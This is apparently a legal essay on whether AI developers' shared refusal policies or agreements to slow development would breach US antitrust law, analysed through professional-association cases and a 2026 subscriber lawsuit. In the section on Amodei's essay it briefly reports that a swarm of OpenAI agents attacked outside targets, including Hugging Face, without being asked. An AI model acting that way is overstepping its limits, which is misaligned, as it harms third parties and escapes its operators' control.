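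The exception for vulnerable patients is somewhat closer to a refusal rule, because it allows the AMA to restrict what a doctor does even if everything he says is true. Developers could cite it to support a narrow rule against their models pressuring users in emotional crisis to buy something. It would do little to justify the rest of Floor C, because an adult who asks a model for legal advice or explicit fiction has not been approached uninvited.

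Four developers also could not defend an agreement by pointing out how few they are. At the Supreme Court, a justice asked Shapiro whether twenty lawyers could form a voluntary club whose members promised not to advertise, then lowered the number to six. Shapiro replied that the violation lay in the agreement, whatever the number, although a court would apply the rule of reason and hear any justification. A law firm could impose the same rule on its own 250 lawyers, because they had already combined their businesses. The developers would resemble the club because their businesses are separate.

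### A reform that came too late

The AMA also argued in its defense that it had changed its rules. In a 1976 statement, it said the public was entitled to useful information about doctors, including their fees, and condemned only false or misleading claims. It attached the statement to its brief in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that states could not forbid lawyers from truthfully advertising the prices of routine services. The AMA issued new interpretations in 1977 and removed the ban on soliciting from its principles in July 1980.

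Judge Mansfield, dissenting in the appeals court, thought this made the order pointless. The AMA had started reviewing its rules promptly after the 1975 ruling on lawyers' fees, before the FTC sued, and had hardly enforced the old ones.

The majority looked more closely at the new 1977 interpretations, which still condemned "self-laudatory" advertisements even if they were accurate. Their list of acceptable media left out newspapers, radio and television, and they mentioned publishing fees only in connection with reputable directories. The AMA had never told its members that the 1971 rules no longer applied, and there was evidence that some doctors still considered them binding. The majority seems right to have wanted an order on these facts. A trade body that wants credit for abandoning a rule should revoke it expressly and tell everyone who has been following it.

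In March 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court split four to four and affirmed the appeals court's judgment in one sentence. A tie leaves the judgment in force but creates no Supreme Court precedent, so the AMA order is weaker authority than the engineers' case. The FTC has written that by then the AMA no longer claimed its conduct had been lawful and contested only jurisdiction. The transcript is less clear, since Minow told a justice that he did challenge the finding that the rules were illegal in December 1975, saying they had complied with the law as it then stood.

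The parties disputed whether section 5 gave the FTC jurisdiction over a nonprofit like the AMA. Minow said his side's experts had classed 91 percent of the AMA's spending as scientific and educational, while the FTC's experts had put the share that benefited doctors economically at 35 to 43 percent. Shapiro pointed instead to the AMA's activities. He referred the justices to an AMA document called "What's the AMA done for you lately?" and said the services it listed included efforts to reduce competition from rival health plans. The Supreme Court did not settle the nonprofit question until the California dentists' case in 1999.

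### What advertising bans did to prices

The FTC based its finding that the AMA's rules harmed competition on many examples of how medical societies had applied them. Minow complained that the FTC had no evidence of how the newer policies affected the price or quality of care. The best-known measurements of how advertising restrictions affect prices are for eyeglasses. State laws on advertising them differed widely, so economists could compare prices across states.

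The economist Lee Benham compared eyeglass prices across states in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972), using a national survey of what people had paid in 1963. Buyers paid an average of $33.04 in states that banned advertising, about 25 percent more than the $26.34 they paid in states that did not restrict it. One explanation is that a shop has less reason to cut its prices if it cannot advertise them. But Benham did not measure the quality of the glasses, and states that banned advertising may have differed in other ways that raised prices.

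An FTC staff study by Bond, Kwoka, Phelan and Whitten (1980), *Effects of Restrictions on Advertising and Commercial Practice in the Professions*, examined the quality of optometrists' work. The researchers trained people to act as patients and sent them to more than 400 optometrists in twelve metropolitan areas, some with strict rules and some with few. The patients had their eyes examined, bought glasses and recorded what the optometrist did. Specialists then checked the prescriptions and the glasses.

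An examination and a pair of glasses cost roughly a third more in the most restrictive cities than in the least restrictive. On average, the examinations were no more thorough there and the glasses no better. Optometrists who advertised tended to give less thorough examinations than their local competitors, but thorough examinations were still available in the same cities. The most restrictive cities usually limited chain stores and other commercial practices as well as advertising, so the study doesn't show that advertising restrictions caused the whole price difference.

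Together the two studies are good evidence against a blanket ban on advertising, but we can learn much less from them about rules that forbid a dangerous service. Glasses are a routine product, and an expert can check afterwards whether they suit the buyer. A bad pair mainly harms the buyer, whereas the people most at risk from a model's help with a pathogen have no part in the transaction.

A study of this size also could not detect rare catastrophes. If each examination carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, the chance that 400 examinations lead to none is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0075. Even if no catastrophe had occurred, the researchers could therefore rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, only a risk greater than about 1 in 130, and a safety rule may be worth having for risks thousands of times smaller.

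The studies also did not look at what happens when a service disappears. Under a refusal floor, a security firm might find that no participating model would test its client's network at any price. A comparison of average prices would not show that loss or an attack the floor had prevented.

### The California dentists and the hard-to-judge service

The California Dental Association's ban on false or misleading advertising resembled the AMA's exception, but the FTC objected to how the association applied it. A dentist who advertised a discount had to state the regular fee, the size of the discount, how long it would last and who qualified for it. These details are easy to give for a single cleaning, but an ad for "20 percent off everything for new patients" might require listing every fee in the practice. The association also objected to general claims about quality. According to an FTC announcement,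 the agency's administrative judge ordered the association to reconsider the membership status of certain dentists it had disciplined, expelled or turned away over advertising.

In 1999 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a quick look was not enough to condemn these rules. Justice David Souter's majority opinion relied on patients' difficulty in judging dental work. Dentists know far more than their patients, who may not be able to tell even afterwards whether the treatment was good. Souter cited the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars.

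Dentistry can illustrate Akerlof's argument. Suppose half the dentists in a town do work worth $200 to a patient, at a cost to themselves of $170, and the other half do work worth $100 at a cost of $80. Patients who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $150. The better dentists cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and patients can buy only the worse work. In such a market, a rule against claims that nobody can check might help the better dentists and strengthen competition.

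Souter thought the disclosure rules might mean that patients saw fewer vague promises of savings but could put more trust in the exact prices that remained. Limits on claims about quality might remove statements that no patient could verify. He found these benefits plausible enough that the FTC had to show actual harm, but he did not find that the rules actually had them. In his view, how much proof a court should demand depended on the "circumstances, details, and logic of a restraint."

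Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought there was already enough evidence of harm. The association had objected to phrases such as "reasonable fees quoted in advance" without checking whether they were untrue for the dentist using them. Breyer accepted that a rule against deception can help patients, but thought the association should have to prove that its rule did. The majority and the dissenters therefore disagreed more about who had to supply the evidence than about the theory.

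That decided the case. The Supreme Court sent it back to the federal appeals court in California, which applied the full rule of reason in 2000 and found that the FTC had not proved that the restrictions harmed competition overall. The appeals court refused to let the agency add evidence and told it to dismiss the complaint, which the FTC did in 2001.

Neither court declared such rules lawful in general, but the result gives competitors more confidence that they can agree on how members describe a service that buyers cannot easily judge. AI models are such a service in some respects. A hospital, for example, cannot easily check a developer's claim that its safeguards are reliable. This reasoning would support shared rules on how developers test and report their safeguards. It gives less support to a refusal floor, because a customer who gets no answer knows what the model failed to provide.

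### Self-government and its critics

Many doctors thought the FTC had misunderstood what a profession is. Michael Halberstam, a physician quoted by Minow, had testified that nothing eroded professionalism more than the idea that a profession could not govern its members' ethical standards. *Doctor Doubt FTC Ruling's Public Benefit* (Wiltshire, 1978), published shortly after Barnes's ruling, reported an objection from Arnold Relman, a professor of medicine, that commercial advertising would give medicine an "entrepreneur cast". On this view, patients trust doctors because doctors do not behave like ordinary sellers, and antitrust law damages that trust by treating them as if they did.

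The AMA had evidence of injuries. Patients, mostly women, testified that they had answered advertisements for cosmetic surgery and suffered terrible operations, and that others who had done the same had died. Minow said the AMA had repeatedly asked the FTC's consumer-protection staff to act against such advertisers and had received no answer. Patients would have no protection if the agency would not act against these advertisers and the profession could not.

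The price evidence answers part of this criticism. The 1980 study found that patients in cities with strict advertising rules paid more but, on average, did not get better examinations or glasses, as they should have if the bans protected quality. The study also gives some support to Barnes's suspicion that a rule adopted against quacks can end up protecting other practitioners' incomes.

It does not answer the complaint about dangerous surgeons, but the FTC's order still let the AMA act against a surgeon's deceptive advertisements, as long as it left honest ones alone. State medical boards, which license and can discipline doctors, can also act against deceptive advertisements. CLEAR's *Physicians and Deceptive Advertising* explains that antitrust law requires a board only to make a reasonable effort to separate truthful claims from those that deceive and injure patients.

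The AMA has since written that distinction into its own guidance on advertising (American Medical Association, 2022), which allows doctors to publicise their fees, training and the credit they offer. The guidance warns against high-pressure publicity that creates unjustified medical expectations, but is not intended to limit any advertising that is not false or deceptive under section 5.

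## First question: have the developers agreed, or do they only have similar policies?

The engineers and the doctors each had a written code, so each group clearly had a common rule. Frontier developers have no common code. Each publishes its own policy on which requests its models refuse, and the policies overlap on subjects such as biological weapons and malicious software. Section 1 applies to the overlap only if the developers agreed on it.

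### Why similar behaviour is not enough

In the late 1940s the owner of a new suburban cinema near Baltimore asked each of the major film distributors for first-run films. They all refused and kept those films for the downtown cinemas. He sued, a jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). Each distributor could have decided for itself that a downtown cinema would sell more tickets. The Court wrote that parallel behaviour can be evidence of an agreement but does not conclusively prove one. If four AI developers turn away a security firm, each citing its own policy, the firm is in much the same position as the cinema owner.

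*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to bring a case alleging that companies with similar conduct had agreed on it. Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, but the large regional companies stayed out of one another's territories. Subscribers sued, alleging that the companies had agreed not to compete. They quoted the head of one company, Qwest, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the complaint should be dismissed because a plaintiff must state facts that make an agreement plausible. It reasoned that former monopolists might well stay in their own territories without any agreement, each expecting its neighbours to do the same. Justice Stevens, who had written the engineers' opinion, dissented because he thought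 the companies should at least have to respond to the allegation.

If a complaint fails this test, the plaintiff never gets to read the defendants' emails, where proof of an agreement would often be. Felstead cites the case for the point that section 1 does not cover tacit coordination, in which a few large competitors watch and follow one another without any understanding between them.

### What makes parallel conduct suspicious

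Lawyers call the extra facts that point to an agreement "plus factors". The usual ones are a shared motive, conduct that would cost each company money unless its rivals did the same, private contacts, and sudden identical changes that nothing else explains. The federal appeals court that covers California applied them in a 2015 case about musical instruments. The leading guitar makers had set minimum advertised prices after pressure from Guitar Center, a large retailer. The court held that this did not suggest an agreement among the makers, because each had its own reason to please its biggest customer. The makers had also met regularly at trade association events, but the court held that this showed only an opportunity to conspire.

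The cost to each company is probably the most useful of these factors for judging refusals. A developer has good reasons to decline detailed help with a pathogen (Floor B) whatever its rivals do, because it could face lawsuits, new legislation and a ruined reputation if someone used the answer. Four developers that tightened their biology rules in the week after a serious incident might all be reacting to the same news.

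Floor C is different because if one developer stopped offering adult fiction, the others could expect to gain its customers. If all four stopped in the same month, with no new law or scandal to explain it, a court would want to know why none of them had tried to win that business.

A developer may lawfully read a rival's published policy, decide it is sensible and copy it word for word. Copying can therefore be an innocent explanation for identical wording, provided one policy was published before the other. Suppose instead that all four developers announced on the same morning that they would help with penetration testing only for firms with more than 12 employees. The number is arbitrary, and four companies would be unlikely to choose it independently.

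### Talking to rivals in public

Companies can make an agreement in the open. In a 1990 case about petrol prices, the same California-based appeals court held that a jury could infer an agreement partly from oil companies' public announcements that they were withdrawing discounts to dealers. The court thought the announcements did little except help the companies coordinate.

Most published refusal policies are easier to defend, because customers need to know what a model will do before they pay for it. The risk comes from wording addressed to competitors, such as "we will stop answering these questions as soon as the other three do," which would tell customers very little.

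Under section 5, only the FTC can act against such an offer, and it can do so even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, one of two publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to set out the terms on which the company would stop competing for its rival's customers.

Anthropic has come fairly close to making a conditional offer on pacing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay from Anthropic's research arm, which said that once companies could check on one another, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". The essay contributed to a policy debate and named no date, model or price, but in it Anthropic still told competitors what it would do and what it wanted from them in return. A similar conditional statement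 about refusals would be riskier, because a rival could accept it the same day by changing its own policy.

### Agreeing through a go-between

Competitors can also agree without speaking to one another. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for its better films and stop showing them in double features. Every copy of the letter listed all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and no one proved that they had discussed it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired. Each distributor knew that the plan needed the others' cooperation and that the others had received the same request, and each took part.

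Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes. The hub is the go-between, the spokes are its separate dealings with each competitor, and the rim is an understanding among the competitors. The case against the guitar makers failed because the plaintiffs pleaded no facts that plausibly suggested a rim.

A shared safety evaluator could become a hub. If four developers hire the same firm to test whether each model obeys its own developer's policy, their contracts are four spokes. But if the firm gives each developer the same list of requests to refuse and mentions that the other three are signing, the arrangement would look much like the Texas letter.

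In 2025, as Felstead describes, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models, without a go-between. The two companies plainly agreed to this testing, but a developer can test a rival's model without promising to change what its own model answers.

### Proof that comes with enforcement

Felstead ranks four versions of a pause scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. The ranking depends largely on how much the participants promise one another. It covers only pauses, so the middle column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for refusals.

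| Pause design | Equivalent for refusals | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing: each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Each developer writes its own refusal policy | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor: each contracts separately with one auditor and pauses when any participant's model fails | Each contracts with one evaluator and adds a refusal when any participant's model proves dangerous | More defensible than a direct pact, but one company's result still limits another's sales |
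| Pausing agreement: developers sign a contract with one another | Developers sign a common list of refusals | Considerable |
| Pausing requirement: the law orders the pause | The law orders the refusal | None for complying with the law |

Felstead thinks there might be an argument for judging the mutual auditor under the rule of reason if it were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion. He also sees a problem for any serious pact. Developers will trust a pause only if each has committed itself, must notify the others of a failed test, can verify that the others have stopped, and faces consequences for cheating. The documents that set this up would also prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

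A refusal floor would need less elaborate monitoring than a pause in training. A developer can check whether a competitor has paused a training run only with access to its data centres, or through an auditor who has it, but can often check whether the competitor's model refuses a request by buying a subscription and asking. Developers who had privately agreed on a floor could therefore police it without leaving inspection reports for a plaintiff to find. But easy checking also makes it easier for developers to follow one another without an agreement, which section 1 allows. A plaintiff would need evidence besides similar refusals to show that they had agreed.

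If an industry body could suspend a member whose model answered a forbidden question, or cut that member off from shared information about attackers, the members would clearly have an agreement and not just similar policies.

### Pledges the companies have already signed

The signatures on a joint pledge prove an agreement, so a plaintiff does not have to infer one, and the important question is what the companies promised. Calling the pledge voluntary does little to help them, as the engineers' society found with a rule it had never formally enforced.

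The closest thing to a refusal floor now in force covers Floor A. In April 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller companies adopted child-safety principles organised by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The companies committed to keeping child sexual abuse material out of their training data, testing whether their models could produce it and building in safeguards against such use. They agreed on something their products should not do, but no lawful customer lost anything because the material is illegal.

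The Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover a wider range of dangers. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI in news reports), made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Because each company sets its own thresholds, two signatories could keep the promise even if their models gave a virologist different answers.

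On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and controls to stop them hacking into systems;
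- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

None of the four layers specifies which requests a company's models must decline, and each company can set its own rules and choose its own evaluator. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method. It therefore does not create the shared hub that would worry an antitrust lawyer most.

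However, the companies also agreed to keep meeting. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes their aim, which is to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems." A standard for testing a model's knowledge of pathogens would fit that description. So might a list of questions about pathogens that every model should refuse, which would give the companies a refusal floor. As in the guitar case, the meetings alone would be little evidence of an agreement on refusals, but they would matter if several companies made the same change to their policies after a meeting. The president's signature does not by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law.

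### Amodei's essay and the replies

A public exchange in September 2026 led to the first lawsuit over a supposed safety agreement among frontier developers. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower improvement in AI models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to.

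Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei conceded that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the U.S. government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

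Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). He was more definite about outside evaluators, writing that OpenAI "will do the same". He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work that would give the public confidence. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan, which seems correct.

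### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly through the exchange on September 12, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They also argue, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, which is nearly the same as the holding against the engineers.

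The plaintiffs object that Amodei's proposal "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If the court accepts that distinction, a refusal policy that each developer wrote for itself would be safe from the same objection, but a shared minimum policy would not.

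Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has said that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety. This is an argument for public regulation, and it is in tension with a claim for damages on the grounds that AI is improving too slowly.

#### Did the replies make an agreement?

The plaintiffs' best argument comes from the Texas cinema case. Amodei issued an invitation to his competitors, each could see that the others had received it, and three of them answered within hours. The plaintiffs also point to a July 2026 statement that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone. If that was true, a company that did slow down was presumably relying on its rivals to do the same.

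How much the statement proves depends partly on who made it. Tom's Hardware reports that the leading labs signed it, but ETV Bharat attributes it to senior staff at several labs. An employee who signs an open letter does not usually commit the company. The signatories also called on governments to act, which the plaintiffs say they do not object to.

Motive could help the plaintiffs too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase plaintiffs would likely quote. Companies that are behind have a less obvious motive, because they would be giving up a chance to catch up.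 A court might take their willingness to slow down as a sign of an agreement, or it might doubt that they had accepted anything.

However, it is hard to say what the companies agreed to do. Nobody named a rate of progress, a model to delay or a date. In the cinema case, by contrast, the distributors knew exactly what the letter asked of them and did most of it. Altman's one specific promise concerned evaluators, and a company can admit evaluators without selling any less. Amodei said the coordination still needed the government's help. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. The attack by OpenAI's agents also gave every developer its own reason to be more careful.

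The claim looks weak on the public statements alone, because they show that the executives agreed with a proposal, not that they agreed to carry it out. Private messages about release dates would make the claim much stronger, as would delays after September 12 that no company could otherwise explain. The plaintiffs would not need the delays to prove a violation, because section 1 forbids the agreement itself, but they could hardly show that they had lost anything without them.

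The same exchange about refusals would have been riskier for the companies. If Amodei had published a list of twenty requests that no model should answer, and Altman had replied, "we will do the same", both would have known exactly what the reply meant. OpenAI could have acted on it that week, and any customer could have checked whether it had.

Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law that would include speed limits on AI development, and calls Anthropic's own first steps towards such a framework "voluntary and unilateral". In September, his plan had the companies coordinating in the second step, whereas the November summary has democratic governments and industry working together. Lobbying and unilateral restraint are the two things the plaintiffs say they accept. Calling the steps "unilateral"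 would not protect Anthropic if evidence showed that it had coordinated with its rivals, but the essay itself describes the company as acting alone.

#### Can subscribers prove a loss?

The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them. A victim of price-fixing can compare the price she paid with the price in a competitive market. These subscribers paid the advertised price for a model that worked as before, and their loss is the better model they would otherwise have had. To measure that loss, they would have to show what each company would have released without the agreement, when, and at what price. Subscribers who sued six days after the essay are very unlikely to have missed out on a model by then. A court can forbid a violation that only threatens a loss, so the plaintiffs may be more likely to win an order against coordination than damages.

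In 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the same federal district dismissed consumers' related claims that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation in search. Those deals were between Google and the companies that distributed its search engine, whereas the AI subscribers allege an agreement among direct rivals. Both groups of consumers, however, complain of a similar harm, that a product never reached them.

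A customer harmed by a refusal floor might have better evidence. A security firm could show that it once used a model to test its clients' networks, that all four developers then withdrew the service, and that the firm has an invoice for the $40,000 it paid a human specialist to do the work instead. But most subscribers never ask a model to break into a network and would have lost nothing, so the firm would find it hard to represent them all in a class action. A floor could therefore lead to a few well-documented claims by businesses, while a pacing agreement is more likely to lead to a claim by a very large class whose loss is speculative.

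### What one developer could owe

Even a weak case is expensive because the class is so large. Suppose the four developers in the invented market together have 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that an unlawful agreement reduced the value of the service by 5 percent for a year.

- Subscriptions for the year: 10,000,000 × $20 × 12 = $2.4 billion
- Loss: 5 percent of $2.4 billion = $120 million
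- Treble damages: 3 × $120 million = $360 million

Each subscriber lost $12 and would receive $36, less any share for the lawyers. The damages depend heavily on how long the agreement lasted. If subscribers had lost money at the same rate for only six days of a thirty-day month, the damages would be $2 million, or $6 million after trebling.

Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could collect the entire $360 million from any one of the four. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for all the harm the conspiracy caused, including harm to the other members' customers, so a Claude subscriber could collect from Google without ever having paid it. The rule protects victims if one of the conspirators goes bankrupt. In most other fields, a defendant who pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others, but the Supreme Court refused to create that right for antitrust defendants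 in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), leaving the matter to Congress.

The smallest of the four developers has 10 percent of the market, and the four together have 95 percent. If subscribers are divided in the same proportions, its customers paid it about $253 million that year, and it could owe more than that.

A company that refuses to settle can be worse off when the other defendants do. Courts subtract what the others have paid only after trebling the damages. If the three larger developers settled for $30 million each, the smallest could still owe $270 million if it lost at trial. It might therefore settle a claim it expected to win, and its lawyers would have good reason to advise against signing a shared floor.

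## Second question: is the floor an output limit, a boycott or a safety standard?

Once a challenger has shown that the developers agreed, the court has to classify the agreement, and the classification can decide the case. The law firm Holland & Knight wrote in 2026 that the outcome for a pacing agreement would depend on whether a court applied the per se rule or the rule of reason. The same is largely true of an agreement on refusals, because the developers could offer evidence about pathogens and malicious software only under the rule of reason, and then only within the limits set in the engineers' case. A challenger will therefore call the floor an output restriction or a group boycott, because courts have applied the per se rule to both, while the developers will call it a safety standard.

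### Agreeing to sell less

In the early 1980s the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could televise. Under its plan for 1982 to 1985, no college could appear more than six times in two seasons. Without this limit, popular teams could have sold more games and unpopular ones would have earned less. On one weekend in 1981, more than 200 stations showed Oklahoma play Southern California while four stations showed The Citadel play Appalachian State, and all four colleges received the same fee. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued the NCAA.

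The Supreme Court ruled against the NCAA by seven votes to two in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA's television plan limited both price and output, and the Court would normally have condemned it without further inquiry. The Court applied the rule of reason instead because colleges cannot produce football unless they agree on some things, such as the rules of the game and who may play. The plan still failed because colleges could hold games without a cap on broadcasts.

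Developers could not claim the same leniency. A football team needs an opponent, but a developer can sell a model without agreeing with other developers on which requests to refuse, as developers do now.

Whether a floor reduces output depends on what the court counts. Suppose the four developers answer 100 million requests a day and Floor B covers 20,000 of them. Refusing those would cut total output by only 0.02 percent, but a security firm that wants a network tested would lose almost all its suppliers. The NCAA case gives the challenger some support for counting only the kind of request the floor covers. The Court treated college football as a separate market because it drew an audience that advertisers could not reach through other programmes. The challenger would need similar evidence that human specialists or ordinary software are poor substitutes for the model's help.

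The developers could reply with a point from O'Keefe's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021). Courts worry about output limits because sellers who keep a product scarce can charge more for it, but competitors who agree to make none of it don't profit from a higher price. That is a fair point about motive, but the customer is still worse off with no supplier than with an expensive one. The outsider in the invented market could also raise its price once the other four had left.

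Holland & Knight define an output restriction as an agreement to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production. They were writing about pacing, but the reference to quality also applies to a floor, because a model that declines a lawful request is a worse product for the person making the request. A challenger could plausibly call a floor an output restriction, though the term fits a pause better.

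### Agreeing not to deal

In a classic group boycott, competitors refuse to deal with someone to hurt a rival. American dress designers did this in the 1930s, when other manufacturers were copying their designs and selling the copies cheaply. Their guild got more than 12,000 shops to promise not to stock copies. It sent investigators into the shops and kept a card index, in which a red card meant that members would not supply that shop. The guild's 176 members sold over 60 percent of the more expensive dresses, so a shop with a red card lost access to most of them.

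In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the FTC did not have to consider the guild's evidence about the harm copying did. Even if copying had been illegal everywhere, the designers could not set up a private system of rules, inspections and punishments to stop it. The ruling suggests that a boycott may be illegal even when its cause is good.

Under a floor, developers refuse a kind of request, whoever makes it, and customers can still buy everything else, so the floor is not by itself a boycott in this sense. The developers would come much closer to what the dress designers did if they enforced the floor through their customers, for instance by refusing to supply a software company that also offered the outsider's model.

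Courts once applied the per se rule to almost anything they called a boycott. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), where a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse at the same price, but it lost its share of the profits. The Court declined to apply the per se rule unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Four developers with 95 percent of sales would have trouble denying market power, so they would have to rely on the fact that the customers they refuse are not usually competitors.

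*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is the closest match to a refusal floor. Insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays before paying, to check whether expensive treatment was necessary, and a group of dentists agreed not to send them. The dentists stopped competing with one another over whether to cooperate with insurers, but they did not set fees or target a rival.

The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule. It said it had been slow to condemn professional rules that way, and that the boycott category generally covered powerful firms that cut off suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists still lost, without the FTC needing a detailed study of the market, because they had jointly withheld something their customers wanted. The Court treated a refusal to compete over the package of services like a refusal to compete over price.

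A hospital or security firm whose request is refused under Floor B could describe its position in almost the same words as the insurers. The developers would answer that an X-ray is harmless to outsiders and that the dentists had a selfish reason to avoid being checked. Both points are true, but they bear on whether the floor is justified and would not stop a court from finding that it restrains competition.

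### Lawyers on strike, and developers who refuse surveillance work

The U.S. Supreme Court in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) was harsher on a group with a more sympathetic cause. In 1983 Washington, D.C., paid private lawyers up to $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it to defend people too poor to hire their own. About 100 lawyers did most of this work and earned nearly all their income from it. The mayor told them there was no money for an increase, so on September 6 about 90 percent of them stopped taking new cases. Within ten days the officials who ran the criminal courts thought the system was close to collapse. On September 20 the city council raised the rate to $35.

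The FTC's administrative judge thought the lawyers had broken the law but wanted to dismiss the complaint, because city officials saw the fee rise as beneficial and there was "no harm done". The commissioners disagreed, estimating that the rise cost an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, about as much as the $4.6 million in fees the city had paid in 1982.

Justice Stevens, who had written the engineers' opinion twelve years earlier, was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that poor defendants got better lawyers after the strike. He held that neither point mattered, because the agreement was a plain restraint on price and output. It was therefore illegal per se, and the FTC did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power.

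The lawyers also claimed First Amendment protection, citing a case in which Black citizens of a Mississippi county boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. Stevens replied that those boycotters sought no special advantage for themselves, whereas the lawyers wanted more money.

That distinction matters for a refusal AI developers might well consider. Suppose the four announce together that their models will not analyse bulk phone records for any government. They don't ask for a higher fee or offer terms on which they would change their minds. Unlike the lawyers, they could say that they gain nothing. Stevens described the lawyers' agreement throughout as a way of raising a price, so the ruling does not obviously cover an agreement that leaves prices alone.

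But the developers also differ from the Mississippi boycotters, who were consumers. Stevens repeated an earlier statement that the precedent does not cover business competitors who "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition in the boycotted market." A developer can profit from a joint refusal without charging a higher fee. If one of the four refused surveillance work alone, it might lose the contract to a rival, but when all four refuse, each can please its privacy-minded customers and staff without losing business to the other three.

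A footnote in the opinion is also unhelpful to developers. The lawyers had argued that they were defending their clients' constitutional right to counsel. Stevens answered that exempting them on that ground would let government contractors escape antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations." Developers who refused surveillance on constitutional grounds would be relying on the same kind of theory.

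A joint refusal with no demand attached would probably avoid the per se rule and be judged the way the Indiana dentists' refusal was, but the dentists still lost. If the developers offered to do the work once the government accepted certain privacy terms, they would be bargaining collectively over a contract, and the lawyers' case would fit much better. The government could both sue as an injured buyer and prosecute. The four developers could still campaign together for a law against bulk surveillance, since Stevens wrote that the lawyers' publicity and lobbying were fully protected.

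### Agreeing on a safety standard

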